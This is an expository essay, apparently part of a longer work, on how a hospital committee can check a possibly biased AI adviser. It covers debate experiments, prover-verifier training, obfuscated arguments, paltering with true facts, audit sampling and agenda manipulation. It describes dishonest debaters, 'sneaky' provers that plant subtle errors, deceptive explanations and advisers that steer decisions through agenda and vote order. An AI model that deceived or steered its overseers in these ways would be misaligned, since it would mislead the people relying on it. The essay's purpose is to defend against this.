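Opposed advisers can also compete by running tests. The adviser that designed its own reporting rule sold 60 devices in every 100, half of them bad. Suppose an opponent tests those 60 further and proves that just one of the 30 good devices is good. Only 29 of the remaining 59 are good, so the committee's probability that any one of them is good falls to 49%, and it buys only the proven device. The first adviser could then win back some sales by revealing more about the other 59. One side or the other can always gain by revealing more until the committee knows everything and buys only the 30 good devices.

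This result depends on each adviser being free to investigate whatever it likes. Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting *Blackwell-connected* if each adviser, whatever the others reveal, can add enough information on its own to reach any possible outcome that is more informative. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that competing advisers never reveal less than colluding ones would, regardless of the advisers' preferences. The guarantee covers equilibria in which advisers don't randomise their choice of test.

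They also give an example where competition fails. Two companies each make a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half of all patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if its chance of working is above 50%. Each company can reveal which patients its own drug works for, or reveal nothing. The table shows the share of all patients who buy from each company.

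| | Company B reveals nothing | Company B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A reveals nothing** | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| **Company A reveals** | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

A company that reveals its results shows most patients that its drug won't work for them, so those who always buy something go to its rival. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, and patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded, they would reveal everything and sell to 68% of patients instead of 50%. Competition would inform patients if each company could test the other's drug, because both would want to expose their rival's failures. The hospital should therefore give both advisers all 40 findings and let each report on any of them.

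Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the senders act at the same time and that none can drown out the others with useless messages. The hospital can meet both conditions by collecting the two cases simultaneously and limiting their length. If advisers take turns, each may keep quiet for fear of provoking the other into revealing more. Still, in a laboratory experiment also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that two competing senders who went one after the other revealed more in total than a single sender did.

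### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a human judge decides which is right. The proposal is meant to help people supervise systems that know more than they do, and it rests on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

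The paper's first experiment resembles the hospital's problem because the debaters could choose facts but not invent them. The judge, a simple image classifier, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% when two opposed debaters chose them. Selection by opponents worked much better than random selection, at least when the judge was a program and the question had a definite answer.

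#### Experiments with human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as a claim that homemade masks filter less well than surgical ones. Half of these judges held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing scientific sources. In another 448, a single copy argued for an answer picked at random, which was wrong about half the time. The judges could question the models in both formats.

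Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while the single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 60%. The difference came mainly from judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose by 7 points after debates and fell by 7 after hearing one adviser. Sceptical judges' accuracy rose by 7 points after debates and by 5 after hearing one adviser. They finished 4.7 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2).

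*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) used less familiar topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). It covered 507 human decisions, and the debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Judges who read a debate improved from 41% to 58%, while those who talked to a single adviser went from 51% to 49%. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

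When Carro and colleagues combined judges' answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 46% to 65%. Discussion after the debate didn't improve individual accuracy, which went from 63% to 62%. This suggests that members of a committee should write down their votes before they talk.

AI judges gained much less from debate. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but cut that of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 72% to 48%. Accuracy changed little for most of the other models. Panels of copies of one model became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus. These results would be a reason for the hospital not to have a cheaper AI system read the debate and summarise it for the committee.

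Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They gave 192 people two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and let them consult a language model that the participants knew was right most of the time. Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both answers. This group had 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for the others, and the researchers found no significant benefit from the arguments. Accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 75%. The arguments helped on questions where the model was wrong, but they made people's stated probabilities less accurate overall, with an average squared error of 0.376, compared with 0.329 without the arguments.

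#### Why the results differ

The studies differ in how reliable the single adviser was.

| Study | Accuracy after both sides | Accuracy after one adviser | How often that adviser was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 70% | 60% | about 50% |
| Carro and colleagues | 58% | 49% | 50% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 73% | 69% | 75% |

Hearing the other side protects people from a wrong adviser, but it can also talk them out of following a right one. Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation of where the balance lies. Their judges were right 84% of the time after hearing a single adviser that was right, and 37% of the time after hearing one that was wrong. If the adviser is right with probability *r*, the judges' accuracy is

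$$0.84\,r + 0.37\,(1-r)$$

This equals the 70% they achieved with debate when *r* is about 0.7. If the single adviser had been right 75% of the time, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people would have done slightly better with it than with debate, at 72%. The calculation assumes that people would respond the same way to a more reliable adviser, but they would probably trust it more.

The two-sided rule is therefore most valuable to a hospital that has good reason to distrust its adviser. A good average record doesn't make the rule unnecessary, because an adviser could be right on 95% of questions and still be wrong on the one where its supplier has money at stake.

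Debate also seems to help most when it gives judges information they lack. Carro and colleagues suggest that their AI judges gained so little partly because those models probably knew most of the facts already. In earlier work they cite, debate helped AI judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but helped little when everyone had the same information. It could also reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. The committee is in the more favourable position, because the advisers have read all 40 findings and it hasn't.

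The participants in Recchia and colleagues' study also never saw the two sides reply to each other. They saw one model-written argument for each answer. In the debates, each side could point out what the other had left out, which is the main protection the hospital wants two advisers to provide.

All these experiments used questions with a known right answer. The committee also has to weigh nurses' time against patients' safety, and no experiment can score that judgement as correct.

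### Unequal advocates

A debate is a fair contest only if both sides are equally persuasive. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether AI debaters meet this condition in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), using 145 questions without a correct answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They treated a position as a model's belief if the model kept choosing it when they repeated and reworded the question. Four models then debated one another before an AI judge, arguing both positions on each question.

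All four models were more persuasive when arguing for the position they believed. But when another AI model compared individual arguments without being told who wrote them, it rated the ones that went against the writer's belief as clearer and more relevant. A model that thinks the device is a bad purchase might therefore write a case for buying it that looks excellent to a reviewer but persuades fewer people than its case against. This could happen even if the model is trying to argue both sides equally well.

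The debaters' skill also affected who won. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates even though it argued both positions, so its success can't have come from having the easier side. If a manufacturer supplies the adviser that argues for its device, and the hospital can afford only a weaker one to argue against it, the committee may buy the device because the manufacturer's adviser is better at arguing. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge also favoured the one that spoke second.

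The hospital can equalize skill by using copies of the same model with equal computing time, and can remove the advantage of speaking second by having them submit their arguments simultaneously. But copies share beliefs and blind spots. If the model underrates nurses' complaints, the copy arguing against the device may leave them out, and mentioning them wouldn't help the other copy's case. The hospital could instead use two different models, hold the debate twice with the sides swapped, and show the committee both versions, though this doubles the committee's reading.

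These experiments used AI judges, so human readers may respond differently. When the researchers told a model about a judge whose views conflicted with its own belief, the model often chose to defend the judge's view instead. The hospital should therefore assign the sides itself and not tell the advisers what individual committee members think.

### Missing sides and false balance

Someone has to decide which sides are presented. Suppose the hospital invites advisers from two rival manufacturers to debate which device it should buy. Each will expose the other's faults, but neither gains from showing that the hospital needs no device. This breaks the condition for full disclosure, because there are facts that no adviser wants known. The hospital needs an adviser for every option it might reasonably choose, including doing nothing, and the advisers should not control which options the hospital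 considers.

A two-sided report can also make lopsided evidence look even. In the earlier example, good devices have 30 findings in favour and 10 against, and bad devices have the reverse. If all findings carry equal weight and each side may present five, every report contains five findings for buying and five against. A rational committee learns nothing from such a report, so it refuses every device and is right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a committee that follows a random draw.

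A less careful committee would do worse. If it took two equal lists to mean even chances, its probability that a device is good would rise from 0.3 to 0.5, which is enough for it to buy. It would then buy every device and be wrong about 70 in every 100. An adviser with a weak case would welcome a two-sided rule, because the format itself makes the case look stronger.

The simplest remedy is to print the total number of findings on each side, as on a fixed form. In this example the committee could tell from the totals alone which devices were good, though real findings differ in weight. The hospital should also let a side submit fewer than five findings, because an adviser that has to fill every slot will pad a weak case, making it look stronger than it is.

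### Measuring even-handedness

To test whether a model treats opposing sides alike, developers give it *paired prompts*, which ask for the same task from opposite positions. Anthropic's test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. A grading model compared the two answers in each pair for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. The differences among the top four are too small to mean much.

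A high score doesn't guarantee that each answer is balanced. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. A model can score as even-handed by writing equally good one-sided essays for both parties, but a person who asks for only one essay gets only one side, so the committee would need to receive both.

Paired prompts are also a weak test of whether the hospital's adviser has held back. The grader gets the two finished cases but not the 40 findings behind them, so it can't detect that the adviser left the false alarms out of the case against. A grader that rates the quality of arguments may also miss a difference in how persuasive they are, as the results on models' beliefs suggest. And a model that treats both sides equally on every topic will score well even where the evidence strongly favours one of them.

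A hospital that uses a single adviser could check more directly by giving the same 40 findings to a second system, asking it to write a stronger case against the device, and showing both versions to staff who don't know which is which. If the staff consistently find the second version more convincing, the adviser did not present the strongest case, either because it was steering the decision or because it isn't good at arguing that side.

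## Requiring claims that the reader can check

Opposing advisers reveal the facts more reliably when they can prove what they say, and requiring checkable claims is meant to ensure that they can.

A message is checkable if the reader can carry out a test that a true claim would pass and a false one would fail. A message can be convincing without being checkable, since it only has to make people believe it. For example, "The evidence from comparable hospitals is encouraging" might convince the committee, but it gives them nothing to look up. Anyone can check the less stirring claim "Ward 6 logged 412 false alarms in March" by counting the false alarms in the log.

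### Convincing explanations of false answers

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how much an explanation can mislead readers who have only its text to judge it by. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI system's verdict on each headline, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

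Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation moved ratings further in the wrong direction, by 0.32 points for false headlines and 0.72 for true ones. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers had not planned this last comparison. Part of the difference may arise because people who already leaned toward the correct answer had less room to change their ratings when the AI agreed with them.

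*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes a false headline saying that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation describes a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. The details make it sound researched, but it gives no source to look up. Another example shows how easily a wrong label goes unnoticed when it isn't checked. The 2024 version lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. That item comes from a trivia experiment, which the 2025 results don't include.

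Deceptive explanations that didn't logically support their verdict were less effective at raising belief in false headlines, though there was no significant difference for true ones. Readers can spot a bad inference from the text alone, but they usually need another source to catch a false claim. The committee therefore needs access to the trial reports and alarm logs, even if the adviser explains itself more clearly.

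### From proofs to forecasts

The strongest kind of checkable claim is a proof that a computer can verify. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve, and many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed it. The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Readers who distrusted OpenAI or doubted the result could run the checker, but they would still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the announcement says. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a formal theorem may not match the informal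 claim it is meant to capture.

The hospital will rarely get a proof, but it can ask for quotations with their sources. Looking up the quotations catches invented ones, which are common enough to matter. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public database of 2,292 court cases involving material that AI had fabricated or that looked suspect. In September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed that a person verify the citations and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

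Exaggerated claims are harder to catch than invented ones. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports a check of its own first draft, in which every quantitative claim had to match a word-for-word quotation from its source. Five of the 15 claims failed, one because the source contradicted it and four because they went further than the evidence, even though the writer had read the sources and was under no deadline. Even when a quotation is accurate, the source may be wrong or may retract the claim in the next sentence.

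If the adviser supplies its data and method, the committee can have someone rerun a calculation. That person has to check each number's source as well as the arithmetic. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A simple test of whether the number appeared anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. A hospital adviser could similarly report a real 20% fall in intensive care deaths as a fall in deaths on general wards.

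Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also checks whether the surrounding text points to the right result. Human reviewers could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified to their source. But it certified only 23% of all the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too. A hospital using such a program should therefore have a person check any claim marked "not verified", rather than treat the label as evidence that the claim is false. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the sound claims, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

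The hospital can check a forecast too, but usually not until after the vote. If the adviser says that the device will raise fewer than 300 false alarms in its first month, the hospital can count them in the alarm log only once it owns the device. An adviser that gives an event a 70% chance also isn't necessarily wrong if the event doesn't happen. But if it makes 50 such forecasts and only 20 come true, when about 35 should, the hospital has good reason to doubt it. Scoring forecasts is therefore most useful for judging an adviser that the hospital will consult repeatedly.

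### Training models to be checkable

Training a model only to give correct answers can make its work harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found this when training OpenAI models to solve school mathematics problems. The solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate as training went on.

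The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. In each round, they first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover was rewarded when the verifier accepted a correct solution, and a sneaky one when it accepted an incorrect solution. They trained the next verifier on both kinds of solution. In the ideal result, the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them (*completeness*), and no sneaky prover can get an incorrect solution accepted (*soundness*).

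Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only a small model as the checker. But the training also produces a sneaky prover practised in writing subtle mistakes. In a pilot study that the researchers say may be flawed, people got worse at spotting those mistakes.

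The checkable model was less accurate, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. It solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They avoid the tax by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the *translator*, rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check while keeping the answer the same. In their tests on small models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained by a method similar to the older one. They didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

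Both methods need training problems with known answers, such as those in school mathematics, because otherwise nobody can tell which solutions to reward. That rules out training on questions like whether a hospital should buy a particular device, which have no known answer. The hospital could still benefit if a model trained on mathematics also learned to lay out a cost calculation clearly, but neither study tested whether the habit carries over to other subjects.

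#### Arguments too tangled to check

Breaking an argument into small claims can make checking harder if a dishonest adviser chooses the pieces. In some forms of AI debate, one side breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other picks one to attack. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into claims so difficult that its opponent can't find the mistake, despite knowing there is one. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it has appeared in experiments as well as in theory.

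Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the opponent's task. A *prover* breaks the argument into subclaims, and the opponent, called the *estimator*, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and must say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If neither side can find the flaw, the estimator wins. A prover therefore gains nothing by making a mistake impossible to find, because the estimator can assign low probabilities that the prover can't show to be unreasonable.

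The method rejects some sound arguments because it requires *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not greatly affect the conclusion. Suppose that the case for the device depends on ten independent assumptions all being true. If each has a 95% chance of being true, the case has a 60% chance of holding, but if each has a 90% chance, that falls to 35%. An argument that needs any six of the ten to be true would hold more than 99% of the time in both cases. The hospital has good reason to distrust an argument that needs all ten anyway, because people can estimate such probabilities only roughly.

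Under these assumptions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average without using much more computing power than a dishonest prover. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original definition of stability. The work is theoretical, so nobody yet knows how well real models would play these roles.

### True parts and a false whole

A checkable-claims rule would not have stopped the one-sided hospital reports, because all 40 findings are true and the committee could confirm any of them. The adviser can also combine true findings to suggest something false. Suppose the adviser reports that another hospital installed the device last January, that its nurses like the early warnings, and that deaths there fell by a fifth over the year, but omits that the hospital doubled its night-time medical staff in February. The committee could check all three statements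 and conclude that the device saves lives.

This is paltering with several facts at once, which Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. They took 1,090 false or unverified rumours from six news events on Twitter. For each rumour, one AI system selected true material that made it seem plausible, a second divided the material into short posts and ordered them, and a third checked the facts and asked for revisions. None of the posts stated the rumour as a fact. Other language models read the posts, reported their conclusions, and only then judged whether the posts supported the rumour.

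Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts described a police officer at the start of the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and later reported his death. This led a model to the conclusion that he was the first victim, though the posts did not give the order of the deaths. The arrangement of the posts strongly affected acceptance, which for that event was 77% with the full procedure and 27% when a single system wrote the posts from one prompt.

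Asking for more opinions helped little. When five copies of a model voted, the majority still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate AI judge that read the posts and all five reports accepted 58% to 70%. The five copies' agreement added no new evidence because they had all read the same posts. A committee has the same problem when all its members read the same report.

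Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. For example, an official closure notice would establish that an airport has closed, but posts about delayed flights and stranded passengers would not. If the posts strongly promoted a claim but none directly supported it, the monitor sent the model a warning. With the monitor and permission to answer "uncertain", four models' rates of correct decisions rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on the original events and by 5.6 to 13.7 points on versions with fictional names.

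A model that accepted no claims would have scored 66% on this test, which makes these gains less impressive. The test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as correct for a rumour. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68% and 77% on the fictional versions, and less on the originals. The monitor also found direct support for only 39% of the true claims in the original set, partly because it can't detect a conclusion that follows from several posts together. For example, a plane's rapid descent might be clear only from comparing two altitude readings.

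The study tested language models, most of them small or old by current standards, so the figures don't show how often people would be fooled. A human committee might ask about staffing, or might trust a tidy story even more than the models did. The results are more relevant to a hospital that has an AI system summarise the adviser's report for its committee.

The hospital can adapt the monitor's question without adopting its strict test. It could require the adviser to write out each conclusion it wants the committee to draw, with evidence for each step in the reasoning. The adviser would then have to state "The device caused the fall in deaths" as a separate claim, and the three true statements would not support it. Someone should also read the whole report. In earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, judges who each saw only one step of an argument caught some bad arguments,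 but their combined verdict was unreliable.

### Claims that are hard to check

A rule that allows only checkable claims favours whichever side has better records, much as the "trials only" rule favoured buying. Anyone can look up a published trial, but there may be no written record of what nurses said about the device. A manufacturer could increase this bias by documenting every benefit and taking complaints only by telephone.

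The hospital can reduce this bias by allowing uncheckable findings in the report, labeled as uncheckable, and by working to make them checkable. For example, if nurses complain about false alarms that nobody has counted, the hospital could ask a ward to log them for two weeks instead of discarding the complaints.

Claims about rare events are hard to check even with a trial. Suppose the manufacturer says a dangerous fault occurs less than once in 10,000 patient-days. A month's trial on a 30-bed ward covers 900 patient-days, so even if the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the trial would show no fault 91% of the time. To support the manufacturer's claim with 95% confidence, the ward would need about 30,000 patient-days without a fault, which would take nearly three years. The committee can more easily check the design records and fault reports from other hospitals, but these are indirect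 evidence.

Claims about values can't be checked, and Zhang and colleagues' method excludes statements without a definite truth value. An adviser can still separate the factual part from the value judgment. In the earlier example, the device raised between five and six false alarms for every deteriorating patient it caught. The hospital can verify that ratio in a trial. The committee should decide whether catching the patient is worth the interruptions, and the adviser shouldn't present its own answer as another finding.

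### Choosing which claims to check

Committees rarely have time to check everything. Suppose that, contrary to the running example, two of the adviser's 40 findings are false, and the committee checks five at random. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, give the probability that a report with *n* claims, *f* of them false, passes a check of *b* claims:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \binom{n-f}{b} \Big/ \binom{n}{b}$$

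If this list contained two false claims, it would still have a 76% chance of passing the check. So if the committee initially thought the list was equally likely to be sound or to contain two false claims, a pass should raise its confidence that the list is sound from 50% to only 57%. The table shows the results for longer and shorter lists.

| Claims in the list | Flawed list passes five checks | Confidence after a pass | Checks needed for 80% confidence |
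|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 |

An adviser can therefore hide false claims by surrounding them with true ones. The committee has to check about half the list, however long it gets, to keep the same confidence. If only one of the 40 claims is false, the committee would need to check 38 to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

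Random checks also treat a false claim about the colour of the casing as seriously as one about deaths. The hospital could improve on them with the following procedure:

1. The adviser numbers every claim, including its conclusions and the links between findings, gives a source for each, and seals the list.
2. The committee marks the claims that would change its decision if they were false, and has someone check all of them.
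3. A public draw picks a sample of the remaining claims.
4. A second person repeats any check that fails. If it fails again, the adviser has to correct the claim, and the hospital checks the rest of the list before the committee votes.

Suppose the committee marks eight of the 40 claims as decisive and draws 12 of the other 32 at random, making 20 checks in all. A careful checker would catch any false claim among the eight. If both false claims were among the other 32, the sample would include at least one of them 62% of the time, compared with 76% for 20 checks spread over the whole list. The hospital would be less likely to catch errors in minor claims but more likely to catch them in decisive ones. At 15 minutes a check, the work would take five hours.

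Those figures assume that the checker makes no mistakes. If a checker notices only 90% of the false claims examined, the chance that a list with two false claims passes 20 random checks rises from 24% to 30%. Extra checks also make it more likely that a true claim will be rejected, as Zhang and colleagues emphasise. A checker who wrongly rejects 2% of true claims would reject at least one claim from an entirely true list 33% of the time over 20 checks, so a second person should repeat any failed check.

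The adviser should have no say in which claims the hospital samples. Zhang and colleagues let a reviewer ask an AI follow-up questions, but its answers can steer the reviewer away from false claims. They therefore count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, as a random draw from a complete list of the claims does.

Bańka and Chudziak suggest either doing more checking when the AI makes more claims or limiting the length of what it writes. The hospital's five-finding limit helps here because one person could check all five findings in little more than an hour.

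## Control over topic, agenda and order under fixed rules

An adviser can steer the committee by choosing which questions its report answers, even if every claim in the report passes checking. Suppose the hospital has fixed the wording of the answers to ten questions comparing the device with its current equipment, and the device does better on four and worse on six. If the adviser picks three questions for the committee to discuss, it can pick three on which the device does better, and every answer will still be true, complete and in the approved wording.

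In *displaced steering*, an AI adviser that is restricted in one way steers a decision through whatever the restriction leaves open. When rules fix how the adviser answers, it can still influence which questions come up, which options a committee compares, and in what order.

The choice of topic also affects how people judge things later. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder found that news coverage changed which problems viewers considered important, and that viewers then gave those problems more weight when judging the president's performance. Suppose the committee scores the device 8 out of 10 for early warning and 3 for its effect on workload, and scores the current equipment 5 and 6. With equal weights, both average 5.5. If a month of questions about early warning leads members to give it 60% of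 the weight, the same scores put the device ahead by 6.0 to 5.4.

### Setting the order of votes

Suppose three committee members are choosing between equipping the whole hospital, running a trial on one ward, and hiring more night nurses.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Device | Trial | Nurses |
| Head nurse | Trial | Nurses | Device |
| Finance director | Nurses | Device | Trial |

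The device beats the trial by two votes to one, the trial beats the nurses, and the nurses beat the device. If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order picks the result, because the option held until last always wins. An adviser that wants the committee to buy the device puts the trial against the nurses first. The trial wins, then loses to the device.

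Members who look ahead can upset this plan. The head nurse can see that if the trial wins the first round, it will lose to the device, her last choice. So she votes for the nurses, who then beat the device. But an adviser that expects this can put the device against the nurses first. The finance director then sees that the nurses would lose to the trial in the second round, and votes for the device to keep the trial from winning. The adviser can sell the device whether or not the members look ahead, as long as it knows how they vote.

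Even when majority preferences don't form a cycle, an adviser can control the outcome by grouping the options. Suppose a committee has nine members. Four prefer the device, then the trial, then doing nothing. Three have the opposite order, and two prefer the trial, then the device, then doing nothing. The trial would beat the device by 5 to 4 and doing nothing by 6 to 3. The adviser first asks whether to run a trial or make a firm decision today, which means choosing between the device and doing nothing. If members vote for the group that contains their favourite, seven of them choose a firm decision, and the device then beats doing nothing by 6 to 3.

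Levine and Plott tried this kind of influence on a real decision, described in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975), a working paper that became two articles in 1977 and 1978. They belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet. They designed an agenda using a mathematical model of how groupings affect votes, and the club chose the fleet Levine and Plott preferred. Because a single meeting has no control group, they also ran several series of experiments. The second article, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), describes control through the agenda alone as possible within a range of circumstances whose boundaries were still unknown.

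### How far a sequence of votes can lead

Cycles become much more common when options vary in more than one way, as budgets do. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) proved that majority votes can then generally lead from almost any option to almost any other, including options that everyone likes less than the starting point. The proof assumes little about preferences, only that small changes in an option don't cause sudden jumps in how much a voter likes it, and that no two voters have identical preferences over any neighbourhood of options.

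Suppose the committee is dividing money between equipment and training. The finance director wants £100,000 for each, the surgeon wants £140,000 for equipment and £100,000 for training, and the head nurse wants the reverse. Each prefers whichever budget is closer to their ideal, measured in a straight line on a graph of the two amounts. The current budget is £110,000 for each.

| Vote | New proposal (equipment, training) | Members in favour |
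|---|---|---|
| 1 | £129,000, £129,000 | Surgeon, head nurse |
| 2 | £72,000, £129,000 | Finance director, head nurse |
| 3 | £72,000, £72,000 | Finance director, surgeon |

Each proposal beats the one before it by two votes to one, yet all three members would rather have kept the original budget.

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains why such an outcome is harder to arrange in practice. The adviser has to know everyone's preferences and be free to introduce as many proposals as it likes, in any order. Members have to vote at each step for the proposal they prefer, even if the difference is slight, without looking ahead. Moving a group far from the centre of its members' views can take an impractically long agenda, or one that jumps between extreme proposals.

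Requiring the final vote to be between the surviving proposal and the original position removes much of this power. Under this rule, the committee in the example will unanimously return to £110,000 for each. Feld and colleagues point out that the agenda setter can then do no better than to offer only its favourite among the options that beat the original position.

### A single recommendation

An adviser that gives one recommendation makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed such offers for public spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, an official who wants the largest possible budget proposes an amount, and if voters reject it, they get a fallback that the official doesn't control.

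Suppose the three members want monitors on 20, 30 and 50 beds, and each dislikes having too many as much as having too few. The hospital has no monitors now. The member who wants 30 would accept up to 60, because 60 is no further from 30 than zero is. The member who wants 20 would accept up to 40, and the one who wants 50 would accept up to 100. An adviser that wants to sell as many monitors as possible therefore proposes 60. Assuming that an indifferent member votes yes, the proposal wins by two votes to one, although all three members would have preferred 50.

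The worse the fallback is, the more the adviser can sell.

| Beds with monitors now | Largest proposal that passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 40 |
| 30 or more | No increase passes |

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The better the old bridge, the less money voters will approve for a new one, although the best size for the new bridge may not depend on the old one. They also suggest a test in Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval to spend more than a statutory amount based on each district's spending in 1916. They predict that districts with a low statutory amount, where a "no" vote would leave schools with almost no budget, would spend more than similar districts with a high one.

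The hospital could therefore reduce its adviser's influence by improving its own fallback. With a standing order for 20 basic monitors, the largest purchase the adviser could get approved would fall from 60 to 40. The hospital, not the adviser, should also write the description of the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters know what will happen if they reject a proposal, but an adviser can make refusal look worse than it is by comparing the device with "no monitoring" when nurses already check patients every hour.

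If members can propose alternatives, the adviser loses most of this power. A proposal for 30 monitors would beat the one for 60 by two votes to one. But Romer and Rosenthal note that open competition between proposals can cycle without reaching a decision, while a controlled agenda always produces one, which a busy committee may value.

### Which option comes first

Elections provide the best evidence on how the order of a list affects choices, because some places randomise the order of candidates. California draws a random alphabet for each election. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) used 29,076 of the state's local elections to estimate that being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote and 4.7 to 5.8 points to their chance of winning. Meredith and Salant had earlier estimated that it raised the chance of winning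 by four to five points, which means that the first candidate wins about one in ten of the elections they would otherwise lose.

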